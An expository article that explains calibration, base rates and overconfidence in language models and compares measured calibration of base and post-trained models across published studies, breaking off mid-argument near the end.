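# Overconfidence in pretrained language models, base rates, and whether an unbiased starting model exists

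## What calibration, base rates and overconfidence mean

A language model is a program that takes a run of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It produces text by drawing tokens from that distribution one after another. When a question has an answer that turns out right or wrong, we can check the model's probabilities against the outcomes. A model is calibrated if the two agree, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in a class of cases, regardless of the details of any one case. Overconfidence is miscalibration in a particular direction, but the word covers two different faults, and a model can have one without the other.

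### Base models and post-trained models

Developers begin by training a base model, or pretrained model, on a single task: predicting the next token of a very large body of text. At each position the training procedure takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and charges the negative logarithm of it. For a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the total is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

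The loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a 50% probability, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true conditional distribution. For a base model, that distribution describes how often text continues in each possible way, which may differ from how often claims are true.

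A post-trained model is a base model that has gone through further training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual process as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it earns reward for responses that people prefer. Developers may also reward correct solutions to tasks that a program can check. Neither reward is for matching probabilities to frequencies, so we can't assume that base and post-trained models are equally well calibrated. Base models often score well on the measures below.

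### Three ways to read a model's confidence

*Token confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an answer. In a multiple-choice test the answer can be a single letter, and one number settles it. For an answer of several tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_L$ to a question $x$, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual product,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}),$$

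where $r$ is any reasoning that the model wrote out first. Each further token multiplies in another number below one, so long answers tend to get low scores. Some researchers use the geometric mean of the factors instead. A variant with the name P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

*Sampled confidence* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer in meaning. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If these wordings have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, the token confidence of the most common wording is 50%, even though the model answers Paris 95% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers, use another language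 model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and take the share of the most frequent form.

*Stated confidence* is the figure or phrase that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this as text, and nothing in next-token prediction forces it to agree with the distribution the answer came from. In practice, it also depends a lot on the form of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. But they passed on 26.8% of the same questions when a correct answer gained one point, an error lost two and passing scored zero. Across the whole test, stated confidence barely correlated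 with sampled confidence (a rank correlation of 0.086). When offered five verbal labels, the one base model in the group used almost only two, "certain" and "no idea".

Token confidence also has a weakness, because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text, for five post-trained models on four sets of questions. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. A claim about a model's confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the confidence was measured and which prompt was used.

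### Calibration and expected calibration error

Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. The usual approximation is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mark bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

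Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, and $|B_m|$ of them in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Researchers differ in what they put into the bins. Guo and colleagues include only the model's chosen answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include all four options of a multiple-choice question, three of which are always wrong. Values computed from all four options therefore can't be compared directly with values computed from the top answer alone.

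How confidence is read from the model matters at least as much. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B on the same questions and options, and report an ECE of 0.04 by P(True) and 0.52 by stated percentage. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares all three readings on a post-trained model, Llama-3-70B. On expert-level physics questions, the ECE was about 0.26 from the probability of the first token, 0.47 from stated confidence and 0.56 from samples, though with only three samples per question.

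The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. A high ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence, or a mixture of the two. In Kim and Kang's experiment, two prompts gave nearly the same mean ECE even though their errors ran in mostly opposite directions. With the bare question in front of the answer, token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and the mean ECE was 0.309. With the original prompt, token confidence was above accuracy in all 20, and the mean ECE was 0.308.

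Dropping the absolute value from the ECE can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this signed calibration error and warns that errors in different bins may cancel, leaving a figure near zero. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the cancellation by adding up the overconfident and underconfident errors separately. The simplest way to show the direction is to report mean confidence minus accuracy next to the ECE.

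### The Brier score and its three parts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. In today's form, for probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ coded 1 or 0, the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. Brier's own version (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern value.

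To see why honesty pays, suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when $p = q$. A score with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the general condition that the forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution she believes in. The logarithmic loss used to train base models is also strictly proper.

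The same algebra, applied bin by bin, splits the score into parts. Let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts with the value $p_k$, let $q_k$ be how often the event followed them, and let $\bar{y}$ be the base rate. Averaging the identity over the bins leaves two sums, one of the squared gaps $(p_k - q_k)^2$ and one of the terms $q_k(1-q_k)$. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the remaining step, which rewrites the second sum as the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the $q_k$:

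$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, measures how well the forecasts separate more likely cases from less likely ones. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on the base rate. If a researcher sorts continuous forecasts into bins, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty only approximates the Brier score.

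Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms without squares by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts with each replaced by how often the event happened when that forecast was given, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is how much the replacement improves the score. Resolution is how much better the replaced forecasts score than the base rate, and uncertainty is the base rate's score. The same comparison works with other scores, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that a split into reliability and resolution holds for strictly proper scores generally.

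### Two forecasters

Two forecasters estimate the chance of a yes on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer turns out to be yes for 20 of them. Forecaster A says 20% every time. Forecaster B says 50% on 40 of the questions, of which 16 turn out yes, and 0% on the other 60, of which 4 turn out yes.

| | Forecast on the 40 | Forecast on the 60 | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
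| What happened | 40% | 6.7% | | | | |
| A | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 50% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| B, pulled in | 40% | 6.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.133 |
| B, pulled in too far | 30% | 13.3% | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.140 |

A is perfectly calibrated but gives no information specific to any one question. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts that repeat the long-run climate average, which are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. B is miscalibrated but has the better Brier score, because B can tell the 40 livelier questions from the 60 duller ones. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast beats the base rate when its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

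B's average forecast is 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, which is exactly the base rate, but its forecasts are too spread out. On the 40 questions, B forecasts 30 points above the base rate when the outcomes justify 20. On the other 60, it forecasts 20 points below when they justify 13.3. Both distances are too large by a factor of 1.5. Dividing them by 1.5 gives forecasts of 40% and 6.7% and lowers the Brier score from 0.140 to 0.133. B's signed calibration error doesn't reveal this problem because the two groups contribute −0.04 and +0.04, which sum to zero.

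The last row of the table shows B's forecasts after they have been made so much less extreme that they are underconfident. Every score in the row is the same as for B's original forecasts. Like ECE, the Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts are overconfident or underconfident.

Finding the factor of 1.5 required knowing the outcomes, and a single factor corrects B completely only because both groups are off by the same proportion. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. Rescaling A's constant 20% would therefore still give every question the same probability.

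Ghosh and colleagues' data contain a case similar to that of A and B. They compared stated and sampled confidence on 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly, so the base rate of right answers was 28%. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for sampled confidence. But it stayed near the base rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 50% after calibration. Ranking the two by ECE alone would put the less informative signal first, because sampled confidence had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

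### Two kinds of overconfidence, and bias

B is overconfident in the sense that B's probabilities are *too far from the base rate*. This sense of overconfidence applies to forecasts of events, and the evidence available to the forecaster determines how far a forecast should be from the base rate.

The other sense of overconfidence is *confidence in one's own answers that exceeds the share that are right*. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, take this sense from psychology and define it as mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions. Their 11 post-trained models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points. The figure depends heavily on the questions. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence, but the actual probability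 of being right was 9.6%. On two easier tests, science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident. People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues think the most likely explanation is statistical: confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so when a test gets harder, accuracy drops more than confidence does.

The same forecast can be overconfident in one of the two senses and underconfident in the other. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the model gives an event a 30% probability, and such events happen 25% of the time. The model moved 10 points from the base rate when it should have moved 5, so its probability is overconfident. But the forecast can also be read as a "no" with 70% confidence, and that answer is right 75% of the time, so it is underconfident. The results differ because the first comparison starts from the base rate, while confidence in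 a yes-or-no answer starts from 50%, whatever the base rate is.

B illustrates the gap as well. If B must answer every question, B says "no" to the 60 with full confidence and is right on 56, and is torn over the 40. Counting half a point for each tie, B has 80% confidence and 76% accuracy, a mere 4 points of overconfidence in B's own answers, in spite of a spread that is half as large again as it should be. (Psychologists also speak of overplacement, the belief that one does better than others. Xu and colleagues test for it, but it concerns a comparison between people or models and has no bearing on either sense here.)

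Bias here means systematic error in one direction. For probabilities, the simplest measure is the average forecast minus the base rate. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes another way of splitting the Brier score, due to Yates, that gives this difference its own term. B is overconfident but has no bias by this measure. A forecaster who said 50% on the 40 questions and 16.7% on the 60 would be biased but not overconfident, because the gap between the two groups would be exactly right but every forecast would be 10 points too high.

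## How well calibrated base models are when measured

### Early measurements

The first measurements of calibration in pretrained language models disagreed, partly because researchers tested different kinds of model on different tasks. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) took BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words, and trained them further on classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were well calibrated on new examples from the same sources as this further training data. Calibration was worse on examples from other sources, but the error was still up to 3.5 times smaller than for models without pretraining. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were a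 poor guide to whether their answers were right.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got better results from much larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They listed the possible answers under letters and read off the probability of each letter. In this format, the largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size. Calibration also depended on the wording of the options, and got worse when the researchers replaced one of them with "none of the above".

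OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version. It shows a reliability diagram for each version on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI didn't release the base model to the public, so most outside researchers couldn't repeat the measurement.

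In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) disputed two claims that many researchers had by then accepted: that pretraining improves calibration and that larger models are better calibrated. They varied six factors: data difficulty, number of training samples, number of training steps, number of trainable parameters, model size, and whether the model was pretrained. The models' confidence kept rising during training, whether or not their predictions were correct, and the team concluded that the models don't learn to be calibrated.

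This conflicts with the Anthropic and OpenAI results less than it seems to, because the studies tested models at different stages of training. Chen and colleagues followed models through training on labelled examples, and Desai and Durrett trained theirs on a task before testing them. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI tested base models straight out of pretraining, which neither of the other groups did. A model could leave pretraining well calibrated and lose its calibration when trained on a few thousand labelled sentences.

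### Six base models and their post-trained versions

Several developers now publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so anyone can compare the two. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They gave each base model a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:", and took the probabilities of A, B, C and D as its confidence. They tested each post-trained model twice, first with the same plain prompt and then with the chat template, which formats text as turns between a user and an assistant. Testing the post-trained models with the plain prompt let them separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the chat format.

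| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
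| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In all six pairs, the post-trained model was more accurate than its base model but had a higher ECE and a worse Brier score. On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131 and the chat template added another 0.027, so post-training accounts for about five sixths of the increase.

The larger base models weren't consistently better calibrated. The larger Llama and Qwen models had a slightly lower ECE than their smaller counterparts, but Gemma 3 27B had the highest ECE of the six, well above Gemma 3 4B.

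The paper describes the ECE and the Brier score as averages over all four options, but the published values look more like scores for the chosen answer alone. For example, Gemma 3 4B in chat format was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, an average over all four options can't exceed 0.36 if the probabilities of the four letters add up to no more than 100%. A model with the same accuracy that always put 100% on its chosen letter would score 0.42 on the chosen answers and 0.21 over all the options. The published score is therefore close to what a model would get on its chosen answers if it were almost certain of each one.

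If that reading is right, we can compare these values with OpenAI's, and the post-trained Gemma's error is almost entirely overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report whether the base models' error is overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Asking base models how confident they are

In their second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same models about one option at a time. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", coded in equal steps from 0 to 1. They took the most probable reply from a fixed set, after adjusting for how probable each reply was when the prompt contained no question. The average ECE over the six models was as follows.

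| Reading | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Base models were better calibrated than their chat-format counterparts in all 18 combinations of model and method of reading confidence. But the method made a larger difference than post-training did. Using stated percentages instead of P(True) raised the base models' average ECE by 0.30, while post-training and the chat format together raised the ECE of stated percentages by 0.22. On average, base models' stated percentages were worse calibrated than post-trained models' P(True).

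When the base models stated percentages, their ECE ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B. These errors are large for this test. Exactly one option in four is right, so a model that answered "25%" every time would have an ECE of zero, like forecaster A.

The paper doesn't give the direction of these errors for base models, but it can be partly worked out from the ECE values. Only a quarter of the options are right, so underconfidence can contribute at most 0.25 to the ECE. Five of the six base models exceed that, so their errors must include some overconfidence. Only Gemma 3 27B's ECE is high enough to prove that stated confidence was too high on average. The four models between 0.35 and 0.46 could be underconfident on average only if they gave right options very little confidence and wrong options a lot, which is unlikely for models that pick the right letter on 49% to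 81% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE of 0.17 could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Other languages and written answers

MMLU in English is a narrow test, and two groups have tested calibration more broadly. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The ECE was 0.051 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.041 for Mistral 7B and 0.023 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained each model on two public collections of instructions with example responses. The ECE rose every time, to between 0.185 and 0.317 for Gemma, but only to between 0.053 and 0.073 for the other two. Their reliability diagrams show overconfidence growing in every language plotted.

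The base models' good calibration scores partly reflect their low accuracy. They answered only 33% to 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and a model that guesses is calibrated as long as it assigns equal probability to each option.

On a harder test with up to ten options in 29 languages, the same base models had an ECE of 0.040, 0.150 and 0.143. Training on instructions slightly improved Mistral's calibration here, to about 0.13 with either collection. But the results reported for this test seem inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 19% and an average entropy of 0.39 for the base Llama. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a value that low implies an average probability of at least 68% for the top option. A model that is 68% confident and 19% accurate should have an ECE near 0.5, if the ECE refers to its top answer. The small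 improvement for Mistral is therefore weak evidence that training on instructions helps calibration.

Multiple-choice tests also give the model the possible answers. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had models write answers to TriviaQA quiz questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. They measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens. In all three families they compared (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2), the post-trained model was worse calibrated than its base model. The post-trained models had an ECE of 0.341 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.212 for Olmo 2 7B and 0.173 for Llama 3.1 8B.

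Tan and colleagues also had each base model score the answers its post-trained version had written, which they propose as a way to correct the post-trained model. The ECE fell to 0.112 for Qwen, 0.027 for Olmo and 0.031 for Llama, so on TriviaQA the base models' probabilities mostly matched how often the answers were correct. This differs slightly from measuring a base model's calibration on its own answers, because the base model might have answered differently.

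The base models were much less well calibrated on three other sets of questions. With the same models, method of computing confidence and form of prompt, their ECE was between 0.23 and 0.32 on Natural Questions, between 0.16 and 0.20 on WebQuestions, and between 0.21 and 0.32 on SQuAD. The post-trained models' own probabilities were worse, with an ECE of 0.36 to 0.60 across the three sets, but even an ECE of 0.3 isn't good calibration by any ordinary standard.

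### Contrary cases

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found that post-training did not generally worsen calibration. They tested 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters on intent classification, which means sorting requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into categories. To measure calibration, they used 500 requests from MASSIVE, a collection made for voice assistants, with 60 possible labels. The prompt listed all the labels and contained no worked examples. Each model wrote its answer as free text, and its confidence was the product of the token probabilities. Eight of the models came in both a base and a post-trained version.

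| Model | Accuracy, base | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.4% | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.4% | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.6% | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.0% | 0.171 | 0.249 |

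Post-training made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. It cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B by more than half. The base Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.396, six times its ECE on MMLU. These exceptions are serious because the models are popular and have respectable accuracy.

However, these results don't show that base models are overconfident. The base Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.8% of the time, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.312 of its calibration error of 0.396. The remaining 0.084 or more must be underconfidence. Underconfidence probably accounts for more than that, because confidence was computed as a product of token probabilities, which tends to be lower for long labels, as Ganesh and colleagues warn. Post-training may have helped the larger Qwen models simply by making them favour one way of writing each label, though nobody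 has tested this.

The low ECE values in the study are also easy to misread. The four base models with the lowest ECE, three Pythia models and GPT-J, scored between 0.032 and 0.053 but were right on only 3% to 13% of the requests. Their ECE was low because they gave their answers almost no probability, which matched how rarely they were right.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) reports a second apparent exception. They asked seven models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four groups: those that claim a direct cause, a conditional cause, a mere correlation, or no relationship. A model listed as "qwen-7b-base" gave most of its answers more than 95% confidence and was right 32.8% of the time. Its ECE was 0.493, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 82%.

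The model's name suggests a base model, which would make this a badly overconfident one, but Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned and use it as an example of the harm such tuning does. It is unclear from the paper alone which version they ran. The result fits the usual pattern if the model was instruction-tuned, but if it was a base model, the result is the clearest known counterexample to the claim that base models are well calibrated, and the paper's explanation for it is wrong.

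The other models in the study show the usual pattern, at an accuracy near chance:

- The four undisputed base models were right on 17.5% to 25.1% of the sentences, with an ECE of 0.067 to 0.151.
- Two Dolly models, which start from Pythia and go through further training on instructions, were about as accurate as their base versions. Their ECE was 0.363 against 0.131 for the smaller pair, and 0.564 against 0.149 for the larger.

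The base models were mildly overconfident here, with a typical confidence of 30% to 35%. Some overconfidence is hard to avoid when a model has to guess among four answers. The four probabilities add up to 100%, so the highest is at least 25%, and any random variation between them pushes it higher, while the model's accuracy stays near 25%.

### Why the results differ

Most of these studies include the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so we can see how much one model's measured calibration varies between studies.

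| Test | Source of the confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU in 42 languages (Huang and colleagues) | Relative probabilities of the listed answers | 0.023 |
| TriviaQA, answers by the post-trained version (Tan and colleagues) | Mean token probability | 0.031 |
| MMLU (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Probability of the letter | 0.066 |
| MMLU (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | P(True) | 0.191 |
| Natural Questions, answers by the post-trained version (Tan and colleagues) | Mean token probability | 0.246 |
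| MMLU (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Stated percentage | 0.348 |
| MASSIVE (Ganesh and colleagues) | Product of the token probabilities | 0.396 |

The values range from 0.02 to 0.40, so whether base models are well calibrated can't depend on the model alone. Several differences between the tests probably contribute to this range.

**Answer format.** Lettered options suit base models because each answer is a single token and the prompt makes clear that a letter comes next. When the model has to write out a label, some of its probability goes to other spellings or to an introductory sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. In the intent study, the probability that went to these alternatives lowered the measured confidence without affecting whether the answer was right.

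Worked examples in the prompt may improve a base model's calibration. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so examples may be its best evidence of what kind of text should follow. Tan and colleagues supplied five examples, while the calibration test on MASSIVE supplied none. Ganesh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B on a separate set of airline requests, with five examples in the prompt. The base model got 88% right and its post-trained version got 31%, compared with 60% and 44% on MASSIVE. This is only a hint that examples help calibration, because the airline test didn't measure calibration and about three quarters of the requests share one label. Examples aren't essential for good calibration, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found low calibration error on MMLU without any.

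**Familiar questions.** Exam questions with lettered answers are common on the web, so a base model has probably seen many of them. Sentences from medical abstracts paired with four categories of causal claim are much rarer. The best evidence that the questions themselves matter comes from Tan and colleagues, who kept the models and method the same and found that Llama's ECE rose from 0.031 on TriviaQA to 0.296 on SQuAD. Each SQuAD question was written about a particular passage, which the prompt in this experiment leaves out. Difficulty may explain as much as familiarity does. Michael and colleagues found that post-trained models become more overconfident as questions get harder, and base models may do the same.

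**Accuracy and the choice of measure.** When models differ in how much they know, differences in their ECE reflect accuracy as well as calibration. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) illustrates this with Qwen3 8B, a post-trained model that can answer with or without reasoning first. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised accuracy from 46.0% to 61.6% and lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.425 to 0.259. After each of three corrections for accuracy, ECE was slightly lower without reasoning.

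This problem doesn't explain the advantage of base models on MMLU. The post-trained models were more accurate, and at a given level of confidence, higher accuracy reduces overconfidence. In the causal study, Pythia and Dolly were about equally accurate but differed greatly in ECE. Accuracy better explains the very low ECE of the weakest base models, which score well because their confidence is low on every question.

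**Instruction data in pretraining.** Base and post-trained models are also not always sharply distinct, because developers sometimes mix instructions and example responses into the pretraining text, as Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes for the first Qwen models. A base model trained on such data may already have some of the habits of a post-trained one. This could explain why "qwen-7b-base" is overconfident, even if it is correctly labeled as a base model. But the two Qwen3 base models had the lowest ECE of the six on MMLU, so a developer's use of such data in one generation of models is a poor guide to the calibration of later ones. Testing the effect would require pretraining two models that differ only in whether they see instruction data, then comparing their calibration on the same questions.

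## Why predicting text should produce calibrated probabilities, and where that stops

Developers don't train base models to be calibrated, yet on some tests the models' confidence is within a few percentage points of their accuracy. A model with the lowest possible log loss would be calibrated because it would reproduce the true distribution of text, but no real model comes close to that loss. A more realistic explanation is that training removes the errors that are easy to correct, and miscalibration is often one of them.

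### The cost of 70% confidence at 60% accuracy

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. If we count only whether the chosen answer is right, the average loss per question is

$$0.6 \times (-\ln 0.7) + 0.4 \times (-\ln 0.3) = 0.696.$$

If the model gave 60% instead, the loss would be 0.673. This lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, or about 3%, without any new information about any particular question.

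The possible reduction in loss shrinks faster than the calibration error. A model that gave 65% could reduce its loss by 0.005, and one that gave 61% could reduce it by only 0.0002. Log loss therefore penalizes large calibration errors strongly and small ones hardly at all.

The correction is simple: multiply the probability of the chosen answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If we write the factor as $e^{\tau}$, then $\tau = 0$ changes nothing, and the slope of the average loss at that point is

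$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = \text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1.$$

A positive slope means the model is overconfident and a slightly smaller factor would lower the loss, while a negative slope means it is underconfident. If the slope is zero, the model is calibrated at this level of confidence, and because the loss is convex in $\tau$, no other factor will lower it.

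A model is *locally loss-optimal* for a set of corrections if none of them would lower its loss on new text. Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues connected this property to calibration in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023). The property is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss. For example, Forecaster A, who always says 20%, is locally loss-optimal for corrections that replace one stated probability with another, but a better-informed forecaster would have a lower loss.

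Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training while the loss on new images goes up. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, while the base language models they tested were all well calibrated when they answered directly. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues saw confidence keep rising when they trained language models on labelled examples.

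### From tokens to meanings

The loss applies to the tokens of one particular wording, but we usually care whether an answer is right, however the model words it. Nakkiran and colleagues bridge the two with a function $B$ that sorts complete answers into groups. For a question $x$, the model's probability for group $k$ is the sum over all the answers $z$ that belong to it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

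If $B$ groups answers by meaning, sampled confidence estimates the largest of these probabilities. The theory also allows any other grouping, such as by language or first letter.

Their main theorem concerns corrections that multiply the probability of every answer in the model's most probable group by a factor that depends on the model's confidence in that group. For any grouping, this confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction lowers the loss. An approximate version covers slightly miscalibrated models. For log loss, it implies that such corrections could lower the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore allows a reduction of at least 0.02 per answer, close to the 0.023 in the example, and an ECE of 0.3 allows a reduction of at least 0.18.

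The theorem holds for every grouping, so it can't by itself explain why a model would be calibrated for some groupings and not for others. This happens because some corrections are much harder to make than others. A language model can change the probability of a meaning only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 70% to Canberra, in any wording, and 30% to Sydney. On questions where it is this confident, it is right 60% of the time. To bring its confidence down to 60%, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

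$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top group if that token comes next. With $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, the multiplier is 0.643 for the opening "Canberra" and 1 for "Sydney". The opening "It's" leaves the chance of Canberra at 70%, so its multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Canberra" has lost 14% of its probability, "Sydney" has gained 33%, and "It's" is unchanged.

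The model therefore needs to estimate its own confidence before it writes anything, because that confidence determines the factor. It also needs to estimate where each opening will lead, but it doesn't need to know the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a base model should be calibrated for a grouping if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the groups.

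They have a full proof only for the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions, which they support with proofs of weaker claims:

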